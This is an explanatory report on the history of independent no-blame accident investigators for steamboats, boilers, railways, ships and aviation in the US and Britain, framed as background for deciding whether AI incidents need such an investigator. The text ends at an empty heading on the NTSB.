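# Independent accident investigators for new technologies, and what an investigator of AI incidents would need

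## What an independent no-blame investigator is

An independent accident investigator is a public body that works out why an accident happened so that others can prevent the next one. It is separate from the company or agency that had the accident (the operator), the authority that sets and enforces the safety rules (the regulator) and the prosecutor. Most also work under a no-blame rule, which means the law limits the investigation's purpose to prevention and leaves fault and compensation to the courts. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created in 1967. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, and thousands of events on railways, roads, pipelines and water.

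Some industries operated for more than a century before they had an independent no-blame investigator, and others, including finance, still have none. Governments now have to decide whether AI incidents warrant one. Most of the evidence on what such an investigator can do and what it needs comes from older industries.

### Four inquiries into one accident

On January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. An accident on that scale leads to several inquiries at once, and the independent one is easy to confuse with the others.

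The operator investigates its own accident because it has to decide whether to keep operating, what to change in its training and whether to discipline anyone. It also expects lawsuits, so its lawyers are often involved. The regulator wants to know whether somebody broke the rules and whether the rules were good enough. In Washington the regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was in an awkward position because it also employs the air traffic controllers. Its controllers at the airport had come to rely too heavily on visual separation, which means letting pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye, and the FAA ended the practice after the crash.

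Courts decide who is legally responsible. In a criminal case, a prosecutor tries to prove that a particular person committed a crime, and in a civil case, the court decides who must pay. Families of the Washington victims and others filed about two dozen lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* (2025), and in December 2025 the Justice Department conceded in one of them that the government "owed a duty of care to plaintiffs, which it breached". It based the admission on the actions of the controller, who had violated procedures on visual separation, and the helicopter pilots, who had failed to keep a proper lookout, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025). Government lawyers also suggested that the jet's pilots and the airlines might share responsibility.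 The airlines asked the court to dismiss the claims against them.

Six weeks later the NTSB finished its own inquiry. Its statement of probable cause begins instead with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, and goes on to the FAA's failure to review such routes or act on warnings about them. Both accounts can be true, because the lawyers were describing a few minutes of one evening and the investigators several years.

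The NTSB's treatment of the controller shows how a no-blame investigation differs from a court case. Its chairwoman gave Congress the board's full analysis in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, with 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the crash. A court would ask whether he fell short of his duty. The NTSB's analysts found that the tower had enough people on shift to split the job in two, that the supervisor had not done so, and that the tower's procedures and training materials contained no specific guidance on when a controller should ask for relief. Someone can write that guidance for future controllers without deciding who was at fault.

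### No blame, strong powers, no orders

A no-blame investigation has only one legal purpose, which is to prevent a recurrence. The current US regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding "with no adverse parties" and rules out determining anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". A British order of 2000 makes prevention the "sole objective" under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. The wording follows the international aviation rules, which require any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate from the safety investigation, as ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) explains. The rule therefore limits the investigator but leaves courts and prosecutors free to pursue blame or liability themselves.

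A no-blame investigator can still say whose failures caused an accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 after takeoff, and the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when the airline took delivery. It determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective FAA enforcement contributed. In law this is a finding about causes and carries no fine or damages, though most readers would call it blame.

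An investigator who punishes nobody still needs evidence that companies may prefer to withhold. It therefore needs compulsory powers, which are legal powers to enter premises, seize evidence, demand records and require answers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, NTSB staff may enter an accident site and inspect any related record or facility, and the board alone decides how to carry out tests and who may witness them. In 2024 Congress also allowed the board to require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recordings, the information needed to read and interpret them, and the design data the board needs to run its own simulations. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents. Under the same title, it can take anyone who ignores a subpoena to a federal court, which can punish further refusal as contempt.

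These powers end once the investigator has gathered the evidence. It then issues safety recommendations, which are published proposals for change that the recipient is usually free to reject. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations from the Washington investigation, with 33 of the recommendations addressed to the FAA and eight to the Army. The FAA had already acted on urgent recommendations from March 2025, but it said only that it would "carefully consider" the new ones, according to NPR's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

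Recipients of NTSB recommendations usually comply in the end. By the board's count, they have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That figure somewhat overstates compliance, because it leaves out recommendations that are still open and because the board itself judges what counts as compliance. The rate was lower for aviation in 2025, when the board closed 17 recommendations as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable. Recipients would presumably comply with binding orders more often, but an investigator that issued them would be a regulator, and after a later accident it would have to investigate its own orders.

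### Independent of whom?

Full independence from the operator is hard to achieve because the people who best understand a new machine tend to work for the company that built it. The NTSB lets companies take part as "parties" in investigations that it controls. Party participants sign an agreement that forbids them to withhold anything relevant to the accident and lets the NTSB remove them for conduct that harms the investigation.

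The United States took longer to make its investigator independent of the regulator. For its first years the NTSB was an independent agency inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress moved it out in 1974, reasoning that no federal agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other". The department's own rules and operations affect safety, so an accident may expose failings in them.

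The government of the day can also put pressure on an investigator through its budget, its appointments or its freedom to publish. Congress limited some of this pressure by requiring the NTSB to send its budget requests and testimony to Congress at the same time as to the White House, and by forbidding any other agency to demand approval first. The president nominates the five board members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, and *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the ruling rolled back 90 years of precedent. A safety board might persuade a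 later court that it is different, but NTSB members can probably no longer count on serving out their terms.

A body can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another. South Korea's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board answers to the prime minister, according to a news report on the appointment of its new chairman (정, 2026, *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*). It is therefore outside the transport ministry but still part of the executive.

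### Why separate the investigator, and what victims lose

A regulator that investigates accidents will eventually have to investigate itself. The FAA had safety data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the Washington airport, with 85 near misses in three years according to the Associated Press report. Its local controllers had also raised concerns. In an FAA inquiry, officials would have been reporting on their own omissions. They might have done so candidly, but if they had cleared the agency, few people would have had reason to believe them. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, a longer defence of investigators' independence published in *Air and Space Law*, also argues from recent accidents.

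People also have an incentive to speak less freely to someone who can punish them, though it is hard to test how much they hold back, since nobody can run the same interview twice. The Washington controller's remark about feeling overwhelmed, for example, is useful for preventing accidents but could hurt him or his employer in a lawsuit. He made it anyway, and the NTSB published it, but one interview is weak evidence. Some countries protect such statements by law, an arrangement called a safe space.

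The American separation between investigation and punishment is also incomplete. The NTSB hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties imposed by the FAA and the Coast Guard, and it received 284 aviation certificate cases in 2025. Its judges sit in a different office from its investigators, but that may not reassure a nervous pilot much.

Many bereaved families want a person or company held to account, which no safety investigation can do. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan in South Korea without its landing gear, slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure that housed guidance antennas. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. Twenty months later, nobody had announced a formal cause, but the police had asked prosecutors to indict seven transport ministry officials for falsifying official documents (95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments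 of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026). The officials had helped to produce press statements saying that the antenna installation met the regulations, and the police say it did not. Nearly 70 other people were under investigation.

Families of 53 victims are also suing Boeing in the United States, partly because they expect higher damages there. According to The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026), they also hope to get Boeing's records on the aircraft's design and systems through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can force the other to produce documents.

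The objection is strong. If officials lied about a concrete wall, they deserve punishment, and a safety recommendation does not punish anyone. A country therefore needs courts as well as an investigator, and the no-blame arrangement already assumes this. The Washington families had their admission of liability before the NTSB finished its investigation. The Korean case is more troubling because the police and the plaintiffs' lawyers became the main sources of explanation while the investigator had no formal finding on the cause. Anyone who worked on those antennas now has good reason to talk to a lawyer before talking to the board.

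### Measuring the delay

Industries can be compared by counting the years from a technology's first public or commercial use. The count can end when an official first has a duty to investigate accidents, when an investigator separate from the regulator first exists, or when a no-blame rule first enters the law. The choice of endpoint changes the count a great deal in US aviation, where the first scheduled airline began carrying paying passengers in Florida in January 1914.

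| Stage in US aviation | Year | Years after 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department has a duty to investigate aircraft accidents | 1926 | 12 |
| An Air Safety Board investigates, inside the aviation authority | 1938 | 24 |
| Investigation and safety rules sit in different agencies | 1958 | 44 |
| The NTSB leaves the Department of Transportation | 1975 | 61 |
| Regulation: hearings have "no adverse parties" | 1979 | 65 |
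| Regulation: investigations do not determine "rights or liabilities" | 1997 | 83 |
| Regulation: the word "blame" appears | 2017 | 103 |

The first end point gives the shortest delay because it requires little. From 1926, the Commerce Department had to investigate crashes, and it also licensed the pilots and certified the aircraft.

The separation of investigator from regulator is harder to date. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, the Air Safety Board of 1938 lasted two years. Its replacement, the Civil Aeronautics Board, both investigated accidents and wrote safety rules. In 1958 a new aviation agency took over the rules and the board kept the investigations, which was a separation of a kind. But in 1967 Congress put investigator and regulator back under one department. The separation that has lasted dates from 1975.

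The date of the third end point depends on how the rule is worded. The 1979 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of hearing* covers only public hearings. By 1997, the rule in *Title 49* covered whole investigations and excluded "rights or liabilities". The current text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. § 831.4*, dated 2017, added "blame" to the list. That addition probably changed little about how investigators worked, so it makes more sense to use the date of the first rule that disclaims liability in any words, which is 1997 at the latest.

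Accurate dates can therefore be used to argue that governments respond to new technology quickly (12 years) or slowly (61 or 83 years), depending on the end point chosen. The 61-year figure is the relevant one for judging whether anyone was in a position to criticise the regulator.

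## Steam boilers, railways and ships: officials investigated early, independence came late

Governments had to decide who should investigate steam accidents about a century before they faced the same choice over aircraft. In Britain, officials were visiting railway accidents by 1840, only ten years after the first main line opened. But they worked for the department that oversaw the railways, and Britain did not separate investigation from oversight until 2005.

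### American steamboats

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came nine years later, aboard the *Washington* in Ohio. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848.

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed as many as 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into the causes of such accidents, and he hired two investigators, one for the Atlantic coast and one for the Mississippi Valley. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, steamboat owners and officers refused to help them, saying that explosions were none of the government's business.

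Ingham had better luck with scientists. He read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for science and the mechanical trades, was studying explosions. He agreed to pay for experiments costing about $1,500, and historians consider this payment the first federal grant for scientific research.

Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work. His team built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one to test explanations for the explosions. The experiments showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to a theory that blamed explosions on the hydrogen. Pumping water into a hot, nearly dry boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, although another theory held that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The team also took test boilers to an abandoned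 quarry and blew them up by feeding in steam gradually, which showed that a boiler could burst without the sudden surge of pressure that rivermen thought necessary. This last result had a practical use, because a working safety valve can relieve pressure that builds slowly.

The Franklin Institute's 1836 report on boiler explosions recommended inspection, minimum standards and penalties, but few people on the rivers read it. The institute printed only 500 separate copies, and confusion about the causes persisted until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts in an edition of 10,000. The institute's experiments explained why boilers explode in general, but nobody yet had the job of investigating individual accidents.

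Congress did not create that job in 1838 either. On April 25 of that year, the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while *Invention & Technology*'s passenger and survivor figures imply more than 180. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and the House now agreed to legislate. The resulting *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required inspections to prevent accidents and set penalties for when they happened. District judges appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid each of them $5 per inspection. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter. In a suit for damages, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

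Neither part worked well. Congress gave the inspectors no criteria, and their only income was fees paid by the owners, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to be worth suing.

Some people thought any such law unnecessary. They argued that owners and crews already had enough reason to be careful, since an explosion would cost owners money and might kill crew members. The Senate Committee on Commerce set out this argument in 1840.

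In August 1852, Congress tried again to make steamboats safer. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the preceding eight months. That looks too high, since the rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

This time the U.S. Congress paid the inspectors from public funds and put them under nine supervising inspectors appointed by the president. The inspectors had to test every passenger steamboat's boilers each year with water pressure well above the working limit, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Their local boards also gained the power to investigate how an engineer or pilot had done his job. A board could summon witnesses, question them under oath, and suspend or revoke his license if he had put lives in danger. Engineers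 and pilots had to report serious accidents to the inspectors or lose their licenses.

That was 45 years after Fulton's first boat, and the investigations were meant to assign blame. The board directed its questions at the crew, although the board itself had passed the boiler as safe. Congress had seen this problem and required a supervising inspector who suspected a board of neglecting its duty to tell the Treasury Secretary, who could remove the inspectors at fault. But the supervising inspector belonged to the same service as the board.

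The Act probably saved many lives. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply 16 explosions on the western rivers in 1852 and 5 in 1853. Deaths fell from about 240 to about 10, but rose above 100 again in 1854. Their regression, which allows for the existing downward trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, implies about 65% fewer explosions per mile traveled after the Act. Better pumps and gauges were spreading at around the same time and may explain some of the improvement. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of it to the pressure tests, and their data cannot show whether questioning engineers after accidents also helped.

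### Britain's boiler inquiries

Britain was slower to act on factory boilers, but the investigators it eventually appointed were more independent. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded deaths from stationary boiler explosions rose from 3 in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 710 in the 1860s. From 1863 to 1868, these explosions killed 390 people, compared with 244 railway passengers killed. Yet the only official inquiry was usually a coroner's inquest, and there was none if nobody had died, as a sponsor of reform told MPs in 1882 (Hansard, the parliamentary record).

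Coroners' juries knew little about boilers and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that such verdicts stopped further inquiry and that people often took them as "a licence for a repetition of neglect". In 1869 the jurors at an Oxford inquest asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner told them he had no authority to pay for one. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, the department that dealt with commerce and transport, each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility.

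In 1855 Fairbairn founded a manufacturers' association in Manchester whose engineers inspected members' boilers, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The boilers they inspected had a good safety record, but membership was voluntary. In 1870 all private inspectors together covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. A parliamentary committee took up the problem that year under a chairman who also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, fearing that owners would feel less responsible for safety, but recommended investigating every explosion. Bartrip concludes that the association almost certainly delayed government action.

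Parliament adopted that recommendation 11 years later, after a run of explosions that included one at Batley in Yorkshire, which killed 16 people. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* required owners to notify the Board of Trade of any explosion within 24 hours or pay a fine of up to £20. The Board could then appoint an independent engineer, who could enter premises, summon witnesses and demand documents. In a serious case, it could order a public hearing before at least two commissioners, including an engineer and a lawyer. The Board had to publish the report in either case.

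These engineers rarely had to judge their own department, because no official inspected factory boilers and Parliament had exempted the steamships that the Board of Trade certified. This separation was largely an accident of how Parliament had divided the work, and it weakened when the *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* extended the inquiries to British ships.

The inquiries could still lead to blame. The investigating court could order anyone it had summoned to pay the costs. An MP's question in Hansard suggests that no court had used this power in the first seven years, during which there were 336 preliminary inquiries and one formal investigation. Trade unions had supported the bill because an official finding of neglect would help injured workers claim under an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries.

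It is hard to show that the inquiries prevented many explosions. Deaths had been falling since about 1870, perhaps because makers had switched from wrought iron to mild steel and improved their construction. The Board published annual reports from 1884, but Bartrip found them largely descriptive, with few general conclusions or proposals for reform. The Earl of Derby had already told the House of Lords in 1882 that bad boilers caused almost all explosions (Hansard). Describing more explosions was useful only if someone then made owners replace their boilers, and no official had the power to do that.

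### British railways: advice without orders

Railways got official investigators much sooner. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on September 15, 1830, and that day a locomotive fatally injured William Huskisson, a prominent MP. In 1840 Parliament required railway companies to report accidents that caused serious injury and allowed the Board of Trade to appoint inspectors. The Board chose officers of the Royal Engineers, who understood construction and had few ties to the companies.

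The inspectors examined new lines and also began to investigate accidents, although for three decades they had no clear legal authority to do so and relied on the companies' cooperation. In 1871 the UK Parliament gave the Board the power to direct an inspector to inquire into any accident that a company had to report, and to order a more formal investigation where it saw fit. Inspectors could now enter railway premises, question staff and demand documents.

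An inspector still could not order a company to change anything after an accident. He wrote a report on the cause, often with recommendations, and the Board sent it to the company and published it. If the company ignored the advice and a similar accident followed, the inspector could point this out in the next report, and newspapers and MPs could take it up. The inspectors spent decades pressing for three precautions in this way: block working, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of track; interlocking, which prevents a signalman from setting points and signals that conflict; and continuous brakes, which act on every carriage in a train instead of only on the engine and a guard's van.

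Many companies adopted these precautions, but others objected to the cost. Governments hesitated to make them compulsory, partly because of the argument that employers would stop taking care once an official took responsibility. Bartrip found this argument in almost every debate on safety inspection, whether of mines, factories or railways.

On June 12, 1889, part of a crowded excursion train rolled backward down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind it. About 80 people died, many of them children. The crew had divided the train on the slope, and its brakes were a type that stopped working on detached carriages. The railway had also sent the second train a fixed time after the first, without checking that the line ahead was clear. Eleven weeks later Parliament empowered the Board of Trade to order all three precautions on passenger railways.

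Published reports had persuaded the willing companies, but the department gained the power to compel the rest only after a disaster. Its inspectors might then have to examine their own department's orders when they investigated an accident.

### Ladbroke Grove and the separate rail investigator

By the 1990s the Railway Inspectorate was part of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The inspectorate approved new railway works, enforced safety law and investigated accidents, and the executive could prosecute the companies involved.

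On October 5, 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided almost head-on with an express. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Railtrack, the company that owned the track and signals, had not solved the problem, and the inspectorate had not forced it to.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry and reported in two parts in 2001. He criticized the inspectorate as well as the companies and recommended a separate body to investigate rail accidents, like those that already existed for air and sea. His main reason was that an investigation may have to examine the regulator's own decisions. His inquiry had done so, but the government could not appoint a senior judge after every derailment.

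An earlier crash showed that a prosecution can delay the public lessons of an accident. In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall, a few miles along the same line, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The public inquiry had to wait for a criminal case to finish and did not open until September 1999, about two weeks before Ladbroke Grove. In both crashes, the train that passed a red signal had no equipment in use that would have stopped it whatever the driver did. An earlier inquiry might not have changed that in time, since fitting such equipment takes years.

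Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in an Act of 2003, and it started work on October 17, 2005, 175 years after the Liverpool and Manchester opened. The branch must investigate accidents that cause death, serious injury or extensive damage, and it may investigate near misses. Its inspectors can enter railway property, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. Like the NTSB's investigators, they work under a no-blame rule. The branch is separate from the safety regulator but is part of the Department for Transport.

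Like the inspectors of 1840, the branch can only make recommendations. It usually addresses them to the safety regulator, which must ensure that the companies concerned consider them. The regulator can take enforcement action of its own, so a railway company that rejects good advice now risks that as well as bad publicity.

### The American railway law of 1910

American railways had carried passengers for about 80 years before Congress gave a federal body general power to investigate their accidents. Around 1900, ten railway employees died for every passenger who did, according to Langlois and colleagues.

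The Accident Reports Act (U.S. Congress, 1910) required every interstate railway to send the Interstate Commerce Commission, its federal regulator, a monthly report under oath on the nature and causes of its accidents. A company that failed to report faced a fine of up to $100 a day. The commission could also investigate serious accidents itself, subpoena witnesses and demand documents. It could publish a report giving the cause and its recommendations when it thought this was in the public interest.

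The Act also contained an evidence bar, a rule that keeps an investigator's report out of court. Nobody could use any part of the railway's or the commission's report in a suit for damages over the accident. Congress was asking companies to swear to the causes of their own accidents every month. Without the bar, an honest report could have helped an injured passenger win a suit, and that risk would have encouraged companies to report as little as possible.

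Under the bar, an injured worker could read the commission's findings but had to prove the same facts in court with other evidence, which must have been expensive for someone suing a railway. British unions had supported the boiler inquiries hoping to avoid that burden. The American bar also applied only to suits for damages, so it did not protect an engineer who feared prosecution or dismissal.

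The rule that railway accident reports can't be used as evidence in civil actions for damages is still in force, under the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*. In 1961, the court in *Yanick v. Pennsylvania Railroad* described the equivalent rule for aviation as almost identical.

Congress had protected the reports but had not made the investigator independent. The commission also enforced the federal rules on brakes and couplings, and it kept investigating accidents on the railways it regulated until 1967, when the NTSB took over determining their causes.

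### Ships: inquiries that could end a career

Passenger steamships began running in Britain in 1812. Five years later a committee of MPs recommended inspecting their boilers, but nothing happened because the government had no engineers to do it. By the 1850s the Board of Trade was certifying passenger steamships, examining masters and mates for certificates of competency, and ordering formal investigations into wrecks. Magistrates or other judges conducted these investigations in public with the help of nautical experts. If they found an officer at fault, he could lose his certificate and his living.

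This was effectively a trial for the officer, and the court had reason to focus on his actions rather than on those of the owner who employed him or the department that wrote the rules.

The *Titanic* inquiry of 1912 had to examine the Board of Trade's own role in the disaster. About 1,500 people had died, and the ship had lifeboat places for only about half of those aboard. It met the Board's requirements, but these dated from 1894, when the largest ships were far smaller. The Board also requested the inquiry, drew up its questions and sent lawyers to examine the witnesses. The judge, Lord Mersey, still blamed the Board for failing to revise its rules. A strong judge could therefore overcome the conflict of interest, but most wrecks did not get a judge of that standing or nearly as much public attention.

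The arrangement lasted until a ferry disaster 75 years later. On March 6, 1987, the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had not made sure they were shut, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains had earlier asked the company for warning lights to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had dismissed the idea.

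Mr Justice Sheen, who conducted the formal investigation, found carelessness at every level of the company. He suspended the captain's certificate for one year and the chief officer's for two, but the managers who had refused the lights held no certificates that he could suspend.

Parliament provided for a chief inspector of marine accidents in 1988, and the Marine Accident Investigation Branch began work in 1989, 177 years after the first passenger steamship service. Marine accident investigators had previously worked in the same part of the Department of Transport that set and enforced the safety rules for ships. The branch's chief inspector answers directly to the transport secretary. Its inspectors can board ships, take documents and question witnesses, but they cannot suspend or cancel anyone's certificate. Ministers also kept the power to order a formal investigation.

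The new branch was weeks old when the dredger *Bowbelle* ran into the pleasure boat *Marchioness* on the Thames on August 20, 1989, killing 51 people. Its inspectors published their report in 1991. The bereaved families campaigned for about a decade for a public hearing at which their own lawyers could question the witnesses. In 2000 a senior judge, Lord Justice Clarke, held the formal investigation they had asked for.

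## Aviation: from a lone inspector to separate boards

Governments began investigating air accidents soon after the first airlines started flying. Britain issued regulations for these investigations in 1922, three years after its first daily airline service, and the United States made them an official duty in 1926. In both countries, the investigators worked for the department that regulated and promoted flying, and it took about half a century to separate them from it.

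### Britain's inspector of accidents

The first British investigators were volunteers. By the end of 1911, 110 pilots had earned certificates from the Royal Aero Club, and nine people had died flying in Britain. The club set up a committee to find out why airplanes crashed. Its first case, in 1912, was a monoplane that came down at Brooklands, killing the pilot and his passenger. The committee sat for three days and heard from eyewitnesses and the designers of the airframe and engine, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 37* (2006). It found that the pilot had lost control in a turn and had probably fallen forward onto the controls because he was not wearing a belt. A British government article, *Air accident error prediction*, gives the committee's verdict as pilot error, but the more useful lesson was that airplanes needed seat belts.

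The committee published 26 reports before the First World War but could not make anyone follow their recommendations. In April 1914 a sergeant fell out of his airplane at about 400 feet while taking the test for his certificate, and the committee recommended seat belts again.

In *AAIB Centenary Conference 14 October 2015*, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch dates its origin to 1915, when Captain George Cockburn became the first Inspector of Accidents for the army's Royal Flying Corps. The Historical Society describes a more gradual start. Cockburn had joined the army's aircraft inspection department before the war, and from March 1914 its duties included examining the wreckage after every fatal crash. A separate accidents department, where Cockburn signed most of the reports, did not open until December 1917.

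That department recorded 2,681 serious accidents to aircraft based in Britain in 1918 and investigated the 231 it thought it might learn from. This was enough to reveal patterns. The front edge of the wing had failed on nine SE5a fighters in the first half of the year, but after modifications it failed on only one in the second half. Investigators also traced a series of Sopwith Camel crashes to poor timber in the wings, and factory inspectors then kept nearly all such timber out of new aircraft. The fixes probably came quickly because the government was buying almost every airplane in the country and could tell the makers what to change.

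In 1919 the investigators moved to the civil aviation side of the Air Ministry, which was trying to get commercial flying started. *The Air Navigation (Investigation of Accidents) Regulations, 1922* gave the investigators compulsory powers. A pilot had to report a serious accident by telegram within 24 hours, and nobody could move a badly damaged aircraft for three days without permission. The inspector could summon the aircraft's owner or hirer and their employees, but not the manufacturer, and anyone who refused faced a fine of up to £50 or three months in prison. These were not yet no-blame investigations, because the inspector could also recommend that a pilot lose his license. The minister decided how much of each report to publish.

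Between the wars, the ministry volunteered very little information. Officials believed that witnesses would speak more frankly in confidence, and they feared legal and insurance trouble if they published conclusions they could not prove. They also wanted to spare the airlines bad publicity.

By 1947 the government was describing these inquiries in terms close to a no-blame rule. After a crash in Kent that January, a junior minister told MPs that the investigation was "solely for the purpose of considering the technical cause" and preventing a recurrence (Hansard's *Kent Air Accident Inquiry*). Ministers had ordered a formal public investigation, with witnesses on oath, only three times since 1922. In August an MP complained that the minister's officials were "sitting as judge in their own case" (Hansard (1947)). His complaint had some basis, because the ministry also ran air traffic control.

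The National Archives' *Civil Air Accidents* records that the investigators moved from one ministry to another for decades. Britain eventually separated investigation from regulation in 1972, 53 years after the first daily airline service, by moving most safety regulation from the government to a new Civil Aviation Authority. The investigators stayed in government and are still a unit of the Department for Transport, where their chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *About us*.

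### Secret findings at the Commerce Department

The American law of 1926 required the Commerce Department to encourage commercial flying as well as regulate it, and to publish the causes of the accidents it investigated. The department's Aeronautics Branch published detailed reports at first. After pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, it switched to half-yearly statistics that gave no findings on particular crashes (Johnson 2000, *The "Rock"*).

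One reason for this was that officials could not subpoena anyone, so they depended on people talking voluntarily. Another was that a published finding might be used in a lawsuit. Railway accident reports had been barred as evidence since 1910, but aviation reports had no such protection. Senator Hiram Bingham told colleagues about a crash that had baffled investigators until a friend of the dead pilot, who would probably not have spoken publicly, admitted in confidence that the two had been drinking before the flight.

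The commerce secretary admitted to a Senate committee that his department had told airlines the causes of their crashes without telling the victims' families. In January 1930, a department inspector let an airline's employees remove and destroy the wreck of one of its planes near Kansas City as soon as they had moved the bodies, explaining, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

On March 31, 1931, an airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard, including Notre Dame football coach Knute Rockne. The public wanted to know why, and the branch gave up its policy of secrecy. It eventually blamed a design flaw and banned the model from carrying passengers until the maker corrected it, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*. But the department still investigated crashes that might have been caused by the radio beacons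 it ran or the pilots it licensed.

### The Cutting crash and the Air Safety Board

That problem became acute on May 6, 1935, when a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the branch was now called, put most of the blame on the airline.

The Senate opened its own inquiry, and at the public hearings in 1936 nearly every witness criticized the bureau. One of the Senate's investigators said that the bureau blamed more than 80% of crashes on the weather or the people flying the plane. That figure could have been accurate, but it left little room for failures by the bureau. TWA's president, who had an obvious interest in saying so, said that the Kansas City radio beam had been off while the plane was overhead in fog. Jay Albert Mount, a former official who had been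 in charge of maintaining the airways, was harder to dismiss. He had found that lights meaning "danger" at one airfield meant "safety" at another, and he testified that the bureau fired him after he described such conditions to the committee. Time's *Transport Safety Search* reported that when Mount accused an assistant director of threatening to smear him, the assistant director jumped up and yelled "That's a lie!"

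Congress concluded that the bureau worked too closely with the companies and was reluctant to admit that its own rules and procedures might have contributed to accidents. In 1938 Congress created a three-member Air Safety Board inside a new Civil Aeronautics Authority to investigate accidents and recommend changes. President Franklin Roosevelt's first two appointees were licensed pilots, according to Time's *Transport*.

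Two years later Roosevelt abolished the board. In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, Roosevelt (1940) complained of friction among the aviation agencies, "particularly within the Air Safety Board". He also called the board "helpless to take positive steps" to prevent a repeat accident, because it could not write rules or suspend certificates. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which replaced it, could do both and would also investigate accidents. *Reorg Plan 4 1940* (1940) promised "independent investigation of aircraft accidents" but, in the same section, gave the job to the body that wrote the safety rules.

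Roosevelt was right that others could ignore the faults the old board found. But pilots and airlines thought he had broken a system that worked. They pointed out that the airlines had gone 15 months without an accident under the old arrangement, then had four fatal ones within about a year of the change, as Time's *Transport Confession* reported. These numbers are too small to prove much, and reorganizing an agency is unlikely to cause crashes within months.

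The new board was also willing to criticize the government. In November 1940, a United Air Lines plane hit a mountain near Salt Lake City, killing ten people. The board found that a government radio beam had been malfunctioning for three hours and that none of the four people responsible for monitoring it had noticed. However, those operators worked for a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Administration. It would have been harder for the board to blame a crash on one of its own rules.

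### The NTSB, inside and then outside the department

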